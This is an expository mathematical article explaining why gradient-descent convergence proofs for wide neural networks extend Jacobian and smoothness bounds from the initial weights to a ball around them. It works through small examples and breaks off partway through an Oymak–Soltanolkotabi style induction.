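# Extending Jacobian and Lipschitz bounds from the initial weights to a ball around them in gradient-descent proofs

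## What does a gradient-descent theorem assume, and where must the assumptions hold?

Gradient descent, the basic method for training a neural network, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. The training error is not a convex function of the weights, so classical convex optimisation theory does not explain why gradient descent should reach a good solution. In practice, gradient descent often drives the training error to zero. From 2018 on, several groups proved that it must do so when the layers are wide enough, with a width polynomial in the number of training examples. *Global convergence of Gradient Descent* (Du and Rangarajan, 2022), a set of university lecture notes, collects these results and proves a two-layer case.

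Most such proofs first show that the network is well behaved at its random initial weights, then extend this to a ball around those weights, and finally show that training never leaves the ball. The reason for using a ball lies in what a convergence theorem assumes and at which points.

### The loss, the Jacobian and the tangent kernel

Fix n training examples. Let θ be the vector of all p weights, f(θ) the vector of the network's n outputs on those examples, and y the vector of targets. The residual r = f(θ) − y lists the errors, and the square loss is

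ℒ(θ) = ½‖f(θ) − y‖² = ½‖r‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The Jacobian J(θ) is the n × p matrix whose entry (i, j) is the derivative of output i with respect to weight j. A small move d in the weights changes the outputs by about Jd, and the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss as Jᵀr. Gradient descent with step size η is therefore

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η J(θₖ)ᵀ rₖ.

The gradient can be small for a good reason or a bad one. Either the residual is small and training is nearly done, or the residual is large and Jᵀ almost wipes it out. The singular values of J measure how close the bad case is. When p ≥ n, the smallest and largest of them are the best constants α and β for which

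α‖u‖ ≤ ‖Jᵀu‖ ≤ β‖u‖ for every vector u of length n.

The tangent kernel K = JJᵀ is the n × n matrix whose entry (i, j) is the inner product of the gradients of outputs i and j. Its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of J, so its smallest eigenvalue is α². If the network has fewer weights than training examples, K cannot have full rank and α is zero, so this theory concerns networks with more weights than examples.

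Training usually starts from random weights. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, draw every weight independently from a standard normal distribution and divide each layer's input by the square root of the previous layer's width. Random weights make it possible to calculate the kernel K(θ₀) at the initial weights θ₀. In the two-layer network of Du and Rangarajan, which uses the ReLU activation max(0, z) and trains only the first layer, entry (i, j) of K(θ₀) is the inner product of inputs i and j times the fraction of neurons active on both. With m neurons, that fraction is an average of m independent variables that are each 0 or 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far such an average strays from its mean) it is likely to be close to its mean when m is large.

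### The descent lemma

A loss is smooth with constant S on a set if its gradient changes by at most S per unit of distance between points of the set. Smoothness is what turns "downhill at θ" into "lower after the step". Write d = −η∇ℒ(θ) for the step. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

ℒ(θ + d) − ℒ(θ) = ⟨∇ℒ(θ), d⟩ + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇ℒ(θ + td) − ∇ℒ(θ), d⟩ dt.

The first term equals −η‖∇ℒ(θ)‖². Smoothness caps the integrand at St‖d‖², so the integral is at most ½S‖d‖² = ½Sη²‖∇ℒ(θ)‖². Adding the two gives the descent lemma:

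ℒ(θ + d) ≤ ℒ(θ) − η(1 − ½Sη)‖∇ℒ(θ)‖².

Any step size η below 2/S lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. Setting η = 1/S gives the largest guaranteed drop, ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖²/(2S).

The bound on the integrand must hold for every t between 0 and 1, that is, at every point on the straight segment from the old weights to the new ones. Sutherland (2024), in *Optimization*, notes that the lemma needs this bound only along the segment, not globally, and warns that the segment may cross a point sharper than either end. For example, gradient descent on |x| from 0.1 with step size 1 lands at −0.9. The curvature is zero at both points, but the value rises from 0.1 to 0.9 because the segment crosses the kink at the origin.

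For the square loss, S comes from the Jacobian. Let θ be the current weights and θ′ a point further along the segment, with residual r′ and Jacobian J′. Then

∇ℒ(θ′) − ∇ℒ(θ) = J′ᵀ(r′ − r) + (J′ − J)ᵀr.

If the singular values of J stay below β on the segment, the outputs move by at most β per unit of weight movement, and the first term has length at most β²‖θ′ − θ‖. If the Jacobian changes by at most L per unit of weight movement, the second term has length at most L‖r‖‖θ′ − θ‖, where r is the residual at the start of the step. We can therefore take S = β² + L‖r‖. As long as the loss keeps falling, ‖r‖ never exceeds the initial error ‖r₀‖, so the constant β² + L‖r₀‖ works for the whole run. Liu and colleagues prescribe a step size of at most the reciprocal of a quantity of this form.

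### Two different Lipschitz constants

A function is Lipschitz with constant C if its value changes by at most C per unit of change in its argument. A neural network has two arguments, its weights and its input, so "the Lipschitz constant of the network" can mean two different numbers. The constant β above is for the weights. It bounds how far the outputs move per unit of change in θ when the training inputs are fixed. The bounds L (on the Jacobian) and S (on the loss gradient) also concern changes in the weights.

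In work on robustness, "Lipschitz constant" usually means the constant with respect to the inputs. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) defines it as the largest norm of the gradient with respect to the input x, with the weights fixed. It limits how much a change to an image can change the output. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, cover Lipschitz dependence on the weights and robustness to changed inputs in separate chapters. The two are easy to confuse because a network can be sensitive to changes in both its inputs and its weights. Newhouse (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, mentions both sensitivities in one sentence and connects them with adversarial examples and divergent training.

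A network's Lipschitz constant in its input and its Lipschitz constant in its weights do not bound each other. For example, the two-layer network f = abx, with weights a and b and scalar input x, has constant |ab| in the input and |x|√(a² + b²) in the weights, at (a, b). With a = 100, b = 0 and x = 1, the input constant is 0 and the weight constant is 100. With a = b = 1 and x = 0.01, the input constant is 1 and the weight constant is about 0.014. Gradient-descent proofs need the constants in the weights, so a certificate that a classifier is insensitive to its input does not determine which step sizes are safe for training it.

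### From the tangent kernel to linear convergence

The descent lemma guarantees progress in proportion to the squared gradient. To conclude that the loss reaches zero, one also has to rule out a small gradient at a large loss. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality does this:

½‖∇ℒ(θ)‖² ≥ μ(ℒ(θ) − ℒ*), with μ > 0,

where ℒ* is the lowest value of the loss. The condition is old. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, recount finding it in two papers of 1963, Polyak's in Russian and Łojasiewicz's in French, and later hearing of a third from the same year in German. It does not require convexity, and it allows many minimisers, which suits networks that can fit their data in many ways.

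For the square loss the PL constant can be read off the tangent kernel. Take ℒ* to be zero, meaning that an exact fit exists. Then

½‖∇ℒ‖² = ½ rᵀJJᵀr = ½ rᵀKr ≥ ½α²‖r‖² = α²ℒ.

So at each point μ = α², the smallest eigenvalue of K there. (Some authors drop the factor ½ from the definition, which doubles the constant.) Liu and colleagues prove this for any set of weights on which the eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive number. As a partial converse, they show that if K is singular at some point, then for some targets y the gradient is zero there but the loss is not.

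Now combine the two ingredients. With η = 1/S, the descent lemma and then the PL inequality give

ℒ(θₖ₊₁) ≤ ℒ(θₖ) − ‖∇ℒ(θₖ)‖²/(2S) ≤ (1 − μ/S) ℒ(θₖ),

and after k steps the loss is at most (1 − μ/S)ᵏ times its starting value. Optimisers call this linear convergence: the loss shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step. Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent*, note that the same argument covers any step size below 2/S, with the factor 1 − 2μη + μSη².

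The ratio S/μ sets the guaranteed rate of convergence. If it is 100, the loss is guaranteed to halve about every 69 steps. In terms of the Jacobian, the ratio is (β² + L‖r₀‖)/α², so a guarantee needs upper and lower bounds on the singular values and a bound on how fast J varies. The lower bound is usually the hardest to prove, and it may be too small to be useful. Karimi and colleagues report Francis Bach's objection that the PL constant may be so small that, for any reasonable number of iterations, the linear rate is slower than the sublinear rate for ordinary convex functions.

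### Which points the proof touches

Each step of the proof uses the PL inequality only at the iterate θₖ, and smoothness only on the segment from θₖ to θₖ₊₁. The proof therefore needs a lower bound on α at every iterate, and bounds on β and L along the segments joining consecutive iterates.

Du and Rangarajan work in the limit of infinitely small steps, where the broken line connecting the iterates becomes a curve and the descent lemma is no longer needed. Their convergence theorem still requires the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to stay above a fixed positive number at every time t, not only at initialization.

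Nobody knows the path before training. It depends on the step size, the safe step size depends on S, and S depends on the path. A usable theorem therefore has to assume its conditions on a set that is sure to contain the path, and the simplest such set is the whole space. The classical result in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) assumes both smoothness and the PL inequality at all points, and its proof then needs only the few lines above. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) likewise states its descent lemma for functions whose gradient is Lipschitz on the whole space.

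For a linear model f(θ) = Aθ, the Jacobian is the matrix A at every θ. Its Lipschitz constant L is therefore 0, and any bound on the Jacobian at the initial weights holds everywhere.

The global assumption is false for neural networks, as the network with weights a and b shows. With input 1 and target 1, its loss is ℒ = ½(ab − 1)², its Jacobian is the row (b, a), and its tangent kernel is a² + b². At a = b = 0 the Jacobian is zero, so the gradient vanishes while the loss is ½, and no positive μ works globally. The second derivative of the loss with respect to a is b², which is unbounded, so no finite S works either. Xu and colleagues prove that both failures occur in two-layer linear networks generally, provided that setting all weights to zero does not minimise the loss.

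Nonlinear activations break these assumptions in further ways. In Sutherland's example, one ReLU neuron with one weight w is trained to output 1 on the input 1. For every negative w the output is 0 and the loss is flat, so a run that starts there never moves. This violates the PL inequality, under which the loss is at its minimum wherever the gradient is zero. Karimi and colleagues observed in their 2016 paper that typical deep networks have stationary points that are not optimal, and they state in their retrospective that the PL inequality cannot hold globally for standard training objectives. Smoothness also fails at large weights. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, bound the change in the gradient by a polynomial in the size of the weights instead of a constant. Petersen and Zech's bound on how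 fast the outputs change with the weights holds only when no weight exceeds some size B, and it grows like B raised to the number of layers.

Both conditions can still hold on part of the space. In the example with a and b, the kernel lies between ¼ and 4 at every point at a distance between ½ and 2 from the origin, and the curvature is bounded there too. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) recounts that, for wide networks, the PL inequality holds on a ball around random initial weights, though it need not hold globally. But the kernel one can calculate in advance is the one at the centre of that ball.

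## Why is a bound at the initial weights not enough?

Suppose that at the random initial weights θ₀, the singular values of the Jacobian lie between two known positive numbers, α₀ and β₀, and the loss has a known curvature. These bounds are pointwise, meaning they are guaranteed only at θ₀, and gradient descent moves the weights away from θ₀. The Jacobian may then degenerate before the error reaches zero, or the curvature may rise above the value used to set the step size. A probability bound proved for a fixed weight vector may also fail at a vector reached by training. Each of these failures occurs even in examples with one or two weights, or with a single random vector.

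### The Jacobian can degenerate on the way

For example, a model with one weight and one training example might have the output f(θ) = θ − θ²/2 and start at θ₀ = 0. Its Jacobian is J(θ) = 1 − θ, so J and the tangent kernel J² both equal 1 at the start. J changes by one unit per unit of movement in θ, so its Lipschitz constant is L = 1.

Let the target be 0.4. The equation θ − θ²/2 = 0.4 has the solution θ = 1 − √0.2 ≈ 0.553, and gradient descent with step size 1 converges to it without overshooting, moving the weight first to 0.4 and then to 0.448. But convergence is slower than the Jacobian at θ₀ suggests. If J were 1 everywhere, the first step would fit the target exactly. Instead, the kernel falls from 1 to 0.2 along the way, so each step near the solution removes only about a fifth of the remaining error.

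With a target of 0.6, the weight moves to 0.6, then to 0.672, and then more and more slowly towards θ = 1, where J = 0. The output there is ½, the largest value f can take, so the error never falls below 0.1. Only targets up to ½ can be fitted. The initial Jacobian, the initial kernel and L are the same as for the target 0.4, and only the distance to the target differs.

No weight produces 0.6 in this example, but the run fails even if a solution exists. Suppose f continues beyond θ = 1 as ½ + (θ − 1)²/2. The Jacobian becomes |1 − θ|, L is still 1, and the output equals 0.6 at θ ≈ 1.447. From θ₀ = 0, gradient descent with step size 1 takes exactly the same steps as before. Each step covers at most 60% of the remaining distance to 1, so gradient descent converges to θ = 1 and never reaches the solution.

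A heuristic count in *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) suggests that, with p weights and n training examples, the weight vectors with a singular kernel form a set whose dimension is p − n + 1 lower than that of the whole space. For p = n = 1, these are isolated points on a line, and no path can go around one. For the network f = ab with one example, the only such point is the origin of the plane, and a path can pass beside it. Extra weights therefore make these points easier to avoid. But the count does not give the distance from θ₀ to the set, and a path that passes close to it still has a tiny α. Belkin describes controlling the smallest eigenvalue over a ball of a given radius as subtle.

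### The curvature can grow

The network f = ab also shows how a step size that looks safe at the start can be too large later. With input 1 and target y, the loss is ½(ab − y)². Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has rows (b², 2ab − y) and (2ab − y, a²). At the origin only the two entries −y remain, so its norm is |y|. The smoothness constant β² + L‖r₀‖ is also |y| there, since β₀ = 0, L = 1 and ‖r₀‖ = |y|. Someone who measured the curvature at small initial weights would therefore conclude that step sizes up to nearly 2/|y| are safe.

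At a minimiser, ab = y and the Hessian has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0, as *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022) notes. Since a² + b² ≥ 2|ab|, the larger eigenvalue is at least 2|y|, with equality only when |a| = |b|. Close to a minimiser, one step multiplies the error by about 1 − η(a² + b²), so the error grows once η exceeds 2/(a² + b²), which is at most 1/|y|. Step sizes between 1/|y| and 2/|y|, the upper half of the range that looked safe at the origin, are therefore unstable at every minimiser.

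For example, suppose y = 1 and gradient descent starts at a = b = 0.1. The Hessian has norm 0.99 there, which suggests a step-size limit of about 2.02. With a step size of 1.2, the output ab climbs from 0.01 to 0.05, 0.22 and 0.82, overshoots to 1.21, falls back to 0.68, and soon alternates between about 0.53 and 1.30 forever instead of converging to 1.

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works out this case (y = 1 and a = b) for all step sizes:

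| Step size | What gradient descent does |
|---|---|
| up to about 0.83 | converges, and the loss falls at every step |
| 0.83 to 1 | converges, but the loss may rise on some steps |
| 1 to about 1.236 | settles into a cycle of two points |
| about 1.236 to 2 | cycles of length 4, 8, 16 and so on, then mostly chaotic motion from about 1.302 |
| above 2 | escapes to infinity from almost every start |

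The first two rows hold for starting points that are not too far out. The escape threshold happens to equal 2/|y|, the limit that the curvature at the origin suggests. This limit separates bounded runs from unbounded ones, but convergence already stops at half of it.

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, replace the numbers a and b by vectors u and v, with output uᵀv, and find the exact critical step size for almost every starting point. With N = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², it is the smaller of

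1/|y| and 8/(N + √(N² − 16y(uᵀv − y))).

For step sizes above 1/|y|, every minimiser is unstable, and gradient descent converges to one only from a set of starting points of measure zero. The other expression matters for large initial weights, where the initial curvature instead suggests step sizes that are too small. At a = b = 3 with y = 1, the Hessian has norm 26, which would limit the step size to 0.077, but the critical value is 0.25. The curvature at θ₀ is thus neither an upper nor a lower limit on the curvature during training. In real networks, too, the curvature often rises during training, up to about 2/η in experiments that Hofmann recalls.

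### The weights after t steps depend on the random draw

The Hoeffding argument that controls the kernel at θ₀ works equally well at a shifted point θ₀ + Δ if we fix Δ before drawing θ₀. It proves that, for each fixed Δ, the kernel at θ₀ + Δ is well conditioned with probability at least 99%.

Training does not use a fixed Δ, because its first step, −ηJ(θ₀)ᵀr₀, depends on the same random numbers as the kernel. After that step the neurons are no longer independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The proof needs a uniform bound, which says that with probability at least 99%, the kernel is well conditioned simultaneously for every Δ in some set. Such a bound covers any point of the set that training visits.

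A bound that holds with high probability for each fixed vector can still fail for a vector that depends on the random draw. Let g have 10,000 independent standard normal entries. For any fixed unit vector u, the projection ⟨g, u⟩ is a standard normal variable, so its size is typically about 1 and exceeds 5 less than once in a million draws. But the direction u = g/‖g‖ gives a projection of ‖g‖, which is about √10,000 = 100. This doesn't contradict the bound for fixed u, because g/‖g‖ changes with each draw.

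An optimiser is especially prone to finding such directions. The gradient of ⟨g, u⟩ with respect to u is g, so gradient ascent on this function moves u in the worst-case direction. The training path of a real network may stay far from the worst case, but a bound for fixed directions does not guarantee this.

For a finite list of directions, we can add up the failure probabilities. A million fixed directions raise the likely maximum only from about 1 to about 5. But the unit sphere contains infinitely many directions, and a grid fine enough to stand in for all of them needs a number of points that is exponential in the dimension. Adding up the failure probabilities over that grid gives a bound of order 100 again. A uniform bound therefore gets looser as the set grows, which is a reason to keep the set small.

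Statistical learning theory has the same problem. A predictor's error on the training data is close to its expected error on new data if the predictor was fixed beforehand, but a trained predictor depends on the data. As Belkin recounts, the classical remedy is a law of large numbers that holds for a whole class of predictors at once, with an extra term that grows with the richness of the class. He similarly requires that, for a wide network to be nearly linear in its weights, its second derivatives be small throughout a ball around the initial weights "rather than just at the point".

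### Continuity gives a neighbourhood but no radius

In a smooth network, the singular values of J depend continuously on the weights, so if the smallest one is α₀ > 0 at θ₀, it stays above α₀/2 at every point of some neighbourhood of θ₀. But continuity alone does not determine how large that neighbourhood is.

Suppose the one-weight model is instead f(θ) = θ − kθ²/2, with k > 0. Its Jacobian is 1 − kθ, which is continuous and equals 1 at θ₀ = 0 for every k. For θ > 0, the Jacobian stays above ½ only until θ = 1/(2k), which is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.0005 for k = 1000. The model's largest output is also 1/(2k), so with k = 1000 gradient descent fails for a target as small as 0.001, even though the continuity argument is as valid as it is for k = 1.

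In a neural network, the constant L corresponds to k and can depend on the width, the depth and the random initial weights, so the neighbourhood can vary with the width. Continuity does not prevent it from shrinking as the width grows, and does not guarantee a solution near θ₀.

Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, study wide networks whose Jacobian J changes substantially during training. They assume that the singular values of J lie between two positive constants on an open set containing all weight vectors that fit the data, and that training never leaves this set. They justify this with μP, a rule for scaling a network with its width so that it keeps learning features. Under μP, they argue, the singular values at θ₀ are close to positive limits, and continuity extends the bounds to a neighbourhood of θ₀.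 Unspecified "stability arguments" along the training path then extend them to the solutions. Neither step gives a distance from θ₀ within which the bounds hold. Extending the bounds to the solutions is the hard part of any such proof, and it should be harder than usual for networks designed so that the Jacobian changes.

This does not make their theorems wrong, because they are conditional on the assumption, however one motivates it. Whittle and colleagues also test the assumption on networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 16,384 neurons, trained on 16 points of a noisy sine curve. Throughout training, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel stayed away from zero and the largest stayed finite. This is relevant evidence because convergence depends on the kernel at the weights that training visits, but the problem is very small. Whittle and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and list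 a rigorous verification among the next steps.

The assumption as written is also too strong. It fails for one of the paper's own examples, the two-weight network f = ab with target 1, because the solutions form an unbounded curve along which the singular value √(a² + b²) has no upper bound. Restricting the assumption to a bounded piece of the curve around the endpoint of training would avoid this, and the paper's local analysis takes place in such a neighbourhood.

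### Gradient descent can diverge when smoothness is only local

The gradient of a loss is locally Lipschitz if every point has a neighbourhood in which some finite constant bounds how fast the gradient changes. Every loss with continuous second derivatives has this property. However, the definition doesn't specify the neighbourhood's radius, and there may be no single constant that works everywhere.

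The loss θ⁴/4, for example, is convex, with its minimum at 0. Varner and Patel (2024) prove in *The Challenges of Optimization For Data Science* that, for every constant step size η, gradient descent on this loss diverges from any start with θ₀² > 2/η. With η = 0.1, that means any start with |θ₀| above about 4.47. A run from 4 moves to −2.4, then to −1.02, and converges. A run from 5 moves to −7.5, then to 34.7, and diverges. In this case the curvature at the start already suggests that the step size is too large, since it is 75 at θ₀ = 5, which calls for a step size below 0.027.

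Shrinking the step sizes does not guarantee convergence when the gradient is only locally Lipschitz. A classical theorem shows that gradient descent drives the gradient to zero if the loss is bounded below, its gradient is Lipschitz on the whole space, and the step sizes shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. For any such sequence of step sizes, Patel and Berahas (2022), in *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients*, construct a loss of one variable with a locally Lipschitz gradient on which gradient descent diverges to infinity.

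The construction uses the points S₀ = 0, S₁ = m₀, S₂ = m₀ + m₁ and so on, where m₀, m₁, … are the step sizes. The loss has slope −1 at each of these points. Between two neighbouring points it dips slightly, climbs over a hump and comes down again, ending higher than it began by half the distance between them. Gradient descent starts at 0, so a step of size m₀ carries it exactly to S₁. The slope there is again −1, so the next step leads to S₂, and every later step also jumps over a hump to the next point. The step sizes have an infinite sum, so the position Sₖ and the loss Sₖ/2 both tend to infinity, while the gradient has size 1 at every point it visits. With step sizes 1, ½, ⅓, …, after 1,000 steps the weight has reached about 7.5 and the loss has risen from 0 to about 3.7.

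The loss is a straight line around every marked point, so its curvature is zero at every point that gradient descent visits. Checking the second derivative at each iterate would therefore not rule out any step size. In the humps, however, the curvature reaches 16/mₖ, which allows steps only up to mₖ/8, so a step of size mₖ is eight times too long. As the steps shrink, the curvature in the humps grows in inverse proportion.

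Patel and Berahas choose the loss to fit the step sizes, so their example refutes a general theorem but does not predict that a given network will diverge. Varner and Patel extend the example to other methods, including Nesterov's accelerated gradient method and several that adapt their step size to past gradients. Methods that test the loss before accepting a step, such as backtracking line search, cannot increase the loss in this way, but Varner and Patel construct losses on which the number of loss evaluations these methods need per accepted step grows exponentially.

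A condition between local and global smoothness would help if networks satisfied it. One popular candidate requires the curvature to grow no faster than a power of the gradient's length. Patel and Varner (2024), in *Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions*, show that deep linear networks trained to classify violate this condition for every power. Their smallest case is a chain of four weights with the loss log(1 + exp(−x₁x₂x₃x₄)). At the weights (1/n, 1, 1, n ln n) with n = 1000, the gradient has length 6.9, while one of the second derivatives is about 47,600. As n increases, the gradient grows like ln n and the second derivative like n(ln n)², which is faster than any power of the gradient. This contradicts their earlier paper, which had bounded the same network's curvature by a constant times the squared gradient.

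Patel and Berahas also prove that a gradient that is only locally Lipschitz still tends to zero with shrinking steps if the iterates stay in a bounded region. A single finite Lipschitz constant holds for the whole bounded region, so the classical argument applies. But that constant depends on the region, so a theorem with a fixed step size needs a region of stated size and a proof that training stays inside it.

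## How does a ball around the initial weights complete the proof?

Suppose that the singular values of the Jacobian stay above some α > 0 everywhere in a Euclidean ball of radius R around the initial weights θ₀. While the weights are in the ball, the PL inequality holds with μ = α², so the error shrinks at a known rate. The steps shrink with the error, so the weights can travel only a limited distance. If that distance is less than R, the weights never leave the ball.

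The bounds keep the weights in the ball, but they are guaranteed only while the weights are in it. A proof by contradiction avoids this circularity. If the weights ever left the ball, there would be a first time they reached its edge. Until then the bounds would have held, limiting how far the weights could have moved. If this limit is smaller than the radius R, the weights cannot have reached the edge, so they never leave the ball.

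Mathematicians call this a bootstrap argument. It assumes that the weights have stayed within distance R of their initial values so far, and must deduce the stronger conclusion that they are within some distance smaller than R. In continuous time the argument considers the first time the weights leave the ball, and for discrete steps it becomes an induction. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) does without such a ball, but notes that convergence proofs for deep networks of finite width often rely on the weights staying near their initial values.

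### The proof for gradient flow

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The weights follow dθ/dt = −Jᵀr, and by the chain rule the residual follows dr/dt = J dθ/dt = −JJᵀr. As long as the residual is not zero, its length therefore changes at the rate

d‖r‖/dt = ⟨r, dr/dt⟩/‖r‖ = −‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖.

Inside the ball, ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ α‖r‖. Using this for one of the two factors ‖Jᵀr‖ gives

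d‖r‖/dt ≤ −α‖Jᵀr‖ = −α‖dθ/dt‖.

The quantity ‖dθ/dt‖ is the speed of the weights, so its integral over time is the length of their path. Integrating from 0 to t gives

‖r(t)‖ + α × (path length up to time t) ≤ ‖r₀‖.

Each unit of path thus lowers the error by at least α units, and there are only ‖r₀‖ units of error to begin with.

Now suppose that R > ‖r₀‖/α and that the weights reach distance R from θ₀ at some time. Let T be the first such time. The weights are in the closed ball up to and including time T, so the inequality holds at T and their path has length at most ‖r₀‖/α, which is less than R. But a path from the centre to the edge has length at least R, so the weights never reach distance R from θ₀.

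The inequality therefore holds for all t, and the whole path has length at most ‖r₀‖/α. A path of finite length converges, so the weights approach a limit inside the ball. Applying ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ α‖r‖ to both factors of ‖Jᵀr‖² gives d‖r‖/dt ≤ −α²‖r‖, so ‖r(t)‖ ≤ e^(−α²t)‖r₀‖ and the limit fits the training data exactly. The proof thus shows that there is a solution within distance ‖r₀‖/α of θ₀, without assuming that one exists.

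A gradient flow can also cease to exist after a finite time, but only if it diverges to infinity, which it can't do while it stays in the ball. Chatterjee (2026) proves this step in detail in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*.

The argument uses only the lower bound α, not β or L, because a flow cannot overshoot. A more obvious bound on the path length uses β. The speed is at most β‖r‖ and the error decays like e^(−α²t), so the path length is at most the integral of βe^(−α²t)‖r₀‖, which is β‖r₀‖/α². This is β/α times ‖r₀‖/α, so with α = 1 and β = 10 the ball would have to be ten times as wide. Liu and colleagues require the PL inequality on a ball whose radius is of order 1/μ, which is the same dependence on 1/α².

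To apply the result, one has to find an R for which the product Rα exceeds the initial error ‖r₀‖. Because α is a lower bound over the ball, it falls as R grows. In the one-weight model f(θ) = θ − θ²/2 with θ₀ = 0, the Jacobian is 1 − θ, so its smallest value on the ball is 1 − R. The product R(1 − R) is largest at R = ½, where it equals ¼. Since the initial error is the size of the target, the theorem covers every target below ¼. For the target 0.6, where training gets stuck at θ = 1, no R satisfies the condition. No R works for the target 0.4 either, although training succeeds there, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

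### A theorem for steps of finite size

Gradient descent proper can jump over the edge of the ball in one step, and its error can rise if the step is too long. The proof therefore needs β and some control on how much the Jacobian varies. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, assume that on the ball of radius

R = 4‖r₀‖/α

the singular values of the Jacobian lie between α and β, and that the Jacobian changes by at most L per unit of movement. Their Theorem 2.1 then allows any step size

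η ≤ (1/(2β²)) · min(1, α²/(L‖r₀‖)),

and guarantees for every step k that

‖rₖ‖² ≤ (1 − ηα²/2)ᵏ ‖r₀‖² and ¼α‖θₖ − θ₀‖ + ‖rₖ‖ ≤ ‖r₀‖.

The total length of the steps is at most 4‖r₀‖/α. The theorem also has a version without L, which assumes that the Jacobians at any two points of the ball differ by at most α²/(2β) and that the step size is at most 1/(2β²). That version allows the Jacobian to jump, as it does in ReLU networks.

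With α = 1, β = 10 and L‖r₀‖ below 1, the largest allowed step size is 1/200. The loss then shrinks by at least 1/400 of its value per step, so it halves within every 277 steps. The descent lemma and the PL inequality give about 69 steps. The radius is four times the radius for gradient flow. In a more general version of the theorem, the radius approaches ‖r₀‖/α as the step size shrinks, but smaller steps slow convergence.

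### The Jacobian averaged along a step

For gradient flow, the Jacobian at the current weights determines how the outputs change. Over a step of finite length the Jacobian itself changes, so the proof uses its average along the segment from θₖ to θₖ₊₁:

J̄ₖ = ∫₀¹ J(θₖ + t(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)) dt.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, f(θₖ₊₁) − f(θₖ) = J̄ₖ(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ), with no approximation. Inserting the gradient step θₖ₊₁ − θₖ = −ηJₖᵀrₖ gives

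rₖ₊₁ = (I − ηJ̄ₖJₖᵀ) rₖ.

The matrix J̄ₖJₖᵀ takes the place of the tangent kernel JₖJₖᵀ. It is generally not symmetric, because its two factors come from different Jacobians.

With a single output, the mean value theorem guarantees a point on the segment whose Jacobian can replace the average, but there may be no such point with two or more outputs. For example, suppose a model has one weight t and two outputs (cos t, sin t). Between t = 0 and t = 2π, the outputs go once around a circle, so their total change is zero. But the derivative has length 1 everywhere, so 2π times the derivative at any single point is not zero.

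Shorter steps don't help. When t increases by a small h, the change in the outputs is a chord of the circle with length 2 sin(h/2), which is slightly less than h, while h times any derivative has length exactly h. The mean value theorem still applies to each output separately, but each output may need a different point. The resulting matrix takes its rows from up to n different Jacobians and need not be the Jacobian at any single point.

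### The induction

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's proof tracks the error and the path length together, as in the proof for gradient flow. Suppose that after k steps

¼α × (length of the first k steps) + ‖rₖ‖ ≤ ‖r₀‖.

The inequality holds trivially for k = 0. Let gₖ = Jₖᵀrₖ be the gradient. We must show that if the inequality holds after k steps, it also holds after k + 1.

The bounds apply to the next point only if it lies in the ball. The step has length η‖gₖ‖ ≤ ηβ‖rₖ‖, which is at most ‖rₖ‖/α because η ≤ 1/(2β²) and α ≤ β. By assumption, the current weights are at most 4(‖r₀‖ − ‖rₖ‖)/α from θ₀. After the step, the distance is at most 4‖r₀‖/α − 3‖rₖ‖/α, which is less than R unless the error is already zero. Since the ball is convex, it also contains the segment between the current and next points, so ‖J̄ₖ‖ ≤ β.

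Next, J̄ₖ must be close to Jₖ. At a fraction t of the way along the step, the Jacobian differs from Jₖ by at most tL times the length of the step. Averaging over t gives

‖J̄ₖ − Jₖ‖ ≤ ½Lηβ‖rₖ‖ ≤ ½Lηβ‖r₀‖ ≤ α²/(4β),

where the last inequality is the second limit on the step size. The proof needs only α²/(2β), which gives ‖(J̄ₖ − Jₖ)Jₖᵀ‖ ≤ α²/2 and hence

⟨rₖ, J̄ₖJₖᵀrₖ⟩ ≥ ‖gₖ‖² − ½α²‖rₖ‖² ≥ ½‖gₖ‖².

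So replacing the kernel by the unsymmetric matrix loses at most half of the progress. Expanding the square of rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − ηJ̄ₖgₖ now gives

‖rₖ₊₁‖² ≤ ‖rₖ‖² − η‖gₖ‖² + η²β²‖gₖ‖² ≤ ‖rₖ‖² − ½η‖gₖ‖²,

because ηβ² ≤ ½. Together with ‖gₖ‖ ≥ α‖rₖ‖, this is the promised rate: the squared error shrinks by at least the factor 1 − ηα²/2.

To get the path length, one needs the error itself and not its square. If a² ≤ b² − 2c for positive a and b, and c is at most b², then a ≤ b − c/b, since the square of b − c/b is b² − 2c + c²/b². With c = ¼η‖gₖ‖² this gives

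‖rₖ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖rₖ‖ − ¼η‖gₖ‖²/‖rₖ‖ ≤ ‖rₖ‖ − ¼αη‖gₖ‖ = ‖rₖ‖ − ¼α‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖.

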